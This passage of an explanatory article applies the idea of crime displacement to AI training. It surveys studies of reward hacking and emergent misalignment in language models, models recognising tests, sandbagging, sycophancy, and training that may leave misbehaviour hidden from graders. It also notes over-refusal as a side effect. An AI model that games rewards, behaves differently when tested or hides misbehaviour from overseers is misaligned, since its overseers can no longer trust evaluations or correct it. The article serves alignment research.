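Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance against the misalignment that can follow from learning to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but the training did not prevent the misalignment. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

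Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have produced less consistent findings. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open-weight models at Britain's AI Security Institute. Most learned to cheat, but the extent of their wider misalignment varied greatly. One model, trained twice with the same method, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of tests after one run and 39 per cent after the other. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became only slightly more misaligned in one version of the experiment and less misaligned in another. According to Jose and Stastny, the team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

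### Repairs that work only in familiar tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common repairs remove emergent misalignment or merely confine it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 8.7 per cent were when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

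Diluting insecure code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data, standard questions produced misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent with GPT-4.1. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code, these rates were still 22.3 and 31.2 per cent.

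After further training on 10,000 examples of harmless conversations, the models gave good answers to standard questions but still gave misaligned ones when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, because instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. The weakness was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which makes the experiment more like the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used.

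The models had learned misalignment in the fishing trip and coding format settings, and the repairs failed to remove it there. On standard tests this looks like displacement, but the misalignment had not moved to those settings. Dubiński and colleagues say the repairs often reduced misalignment there too, which is a small diffusion of benefits. The main danger is that a developer will assume the result on standard questions holds everywhere.

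### Is there a fixed stock of misalignment?

If a model had a fixed amount of misalignment, like the inner drive that criminologists once blamed for crime, reducing one unwanted behaviour would increase another by about as much. Emergent misalignment, in which one kind of bad training can increase many bad behaviours, is evidence against this idea. The idea also fails if training in good behaviour can reduce many bad behaviours.

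In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They compared it with a copy that received the same amount of training without the replacement. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

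In a second experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and significantly worse on only one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a further check, the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. The improvements disappeared, so they came from the reward for good behaviour, not from the subject matter.

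Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and 2.7 per cent in everyday chats, compared with 1.5 per cent. If those requests were harmless, the extra refusals are a new harm that a count of deceptive or dangerous answers would not include. They don't explain the main result, however, because the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only the answers where neither model had refused.

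Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the results of many evaluations across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but clearly positive. It would have been slightly negative if every model had the same total amount of misbehaviour, divided up in different ways, because a model that did well on one evaluation would tend to do worse on others. Good behaviour therefore seems to have some shared causes, but knowing that a model did well on one evaluation doesn't help much in predicting how it will do on any particular other one.

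The same training method can also reduce one fault and increase another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or repeated. They applied these methods to 108 open-weight models that they had fine-tuned to show one of four faults. The most successful methods reduced reward hacking in 80 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75 per cent. But sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method, and usually rose in the others.

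The researchers induced reward hacking and sycophancy in separate models, so the results don't show that one turned into the other. They suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear only under some wordings and strengthens those that appear under most. A developer who applied it to a model with both faults could see reward hacking fall and sycophancy rise, even though neither change caused the other. The result would look like displacement to the user, but to prevent it the developer would have to change the training method rather than look for a motive that had shifted from reward hacking to sycophancy.

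### Models that recognise tests

All of these results depend on tests, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of 413 tests from transcripts of 333 real uses of AI. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

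That experiment measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Evidence on how much recognising a test affects their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its statements are an incomplete guide to whether it has recognised one.

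In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models against covert behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a task, and had difficulty interpreting the results. A model that acts covertly less often in tests after such training may have become more honest or better at recognising the tests. Other training could also make models better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that, during training meant to improve their capabilities, o3 and later models began to reason more often about how tasks were graded or overseen.

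A test can become useless if the model recognises it as a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 evaluations built from real conversations, with users' private details protected. The model with the extra training did better on 14 of them, so its improvement was not limited to artificial tests. But its average gain on these 16 was 3.6 percentage points, while its gain on the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. Some of the larger gain could come from the model recognising tests, although the two groups of evaluations also measured different things.

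### A displacement quotient for model behaviour

A developer could adapt the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to compare two behaviours instead of two areas. Let A be the percentage of test runs in which a model shows the treated behaviour, and B the percentage in which it shows an untreated one. A control model starts from the same parameters and gets the same amount of other training, but no training against A. Then

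WDQ = (change in B − control's change in B) / (change in A − control's change in A)

The original measure divides by the control area's crime count. Subtracting works better here because a control model may never show the behaviour, which would mean dividing by zero.

In an invented example, the treated behaviour falls from 30 to 5 per cent, and the control model doesn't change.

| Untreated behaviour | Calculation | WDQ | Meaning |
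|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10 to 15 per cent | 5 / −25 | −0.2 | Displacement of a fifth |
| Falls from 10 to 6 per cent | −4 / −25 | +0.16 | Diffusion of benefits |

A control model can change too. Golechha and colleagues trained one without any chance to cheat, and it still became slightly more misaligned. If the untreated behaviour in the invented example also rose from 10 to 13 per cent in the control model, only 2 of the 5 points would be due to the treatment, and the WDQ would be −0.08.

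A developer would also need many tests and several training runs. With 100 tests before training and 100 after, a measured rise from 10 to 15 per cent could reflect a true change anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14. With 1,000 tests each time, the range would be a rise of 2 to 8 points. More tests of the same model do not show how much the result varies between training runs. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, it varied from 39 to 65 per cent.

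Choosing B is as difficult as choosing the neighbouring area in a study of crime displacement. Li, Dai and colleagues' results suggest checking behaviour both on tasks that resemble the training and on more distant ones. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest asking the same questions in several formats. Evaluators also have to convert the percentages into harm. Suppose the treated behaviour arises in programming tasks and the untreated one in negotiations, and users give the model 1,000 programming tasks for every 100 negotiations. The training then prevents 250 harmful acts and adds 5, so the leakage rate is 0.02 instead of the 0.2 calculated from the percentages. If each of the 5 added acts does 50 times as much harm as each act prevented, the training has no net benefit.

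A more serious problem arises if training selects for concealment. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and a grader cannot penalise misbehaviour it misses. If a model sometimes misbehaves openly and sometimes in ways the grader doesn't notice, training can remove the open misbehaviour and leave or strengthen the hidden kind. Evaluators of policing seldom face this problem in the same form, because crime records don't normally change offenders' behaviour directly.

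Suppose that in ordinary use the treated behaviour falls only from 30 to 25 per cent, while the untreated one rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The true WDQ is −1, so displacement is complete. But if tests show the treated behaviour at 5 per cent and the untreated one at 6 per cent, the developer calculates a WDQ of +0.16 and concludes that the benefits have spread. Comparison with a control model can't correct the error, because the control has not had the training that taught the treated model to hide its behaviour. Testing on tasks not used in training would help only if the model did not hide its behaviour there too.
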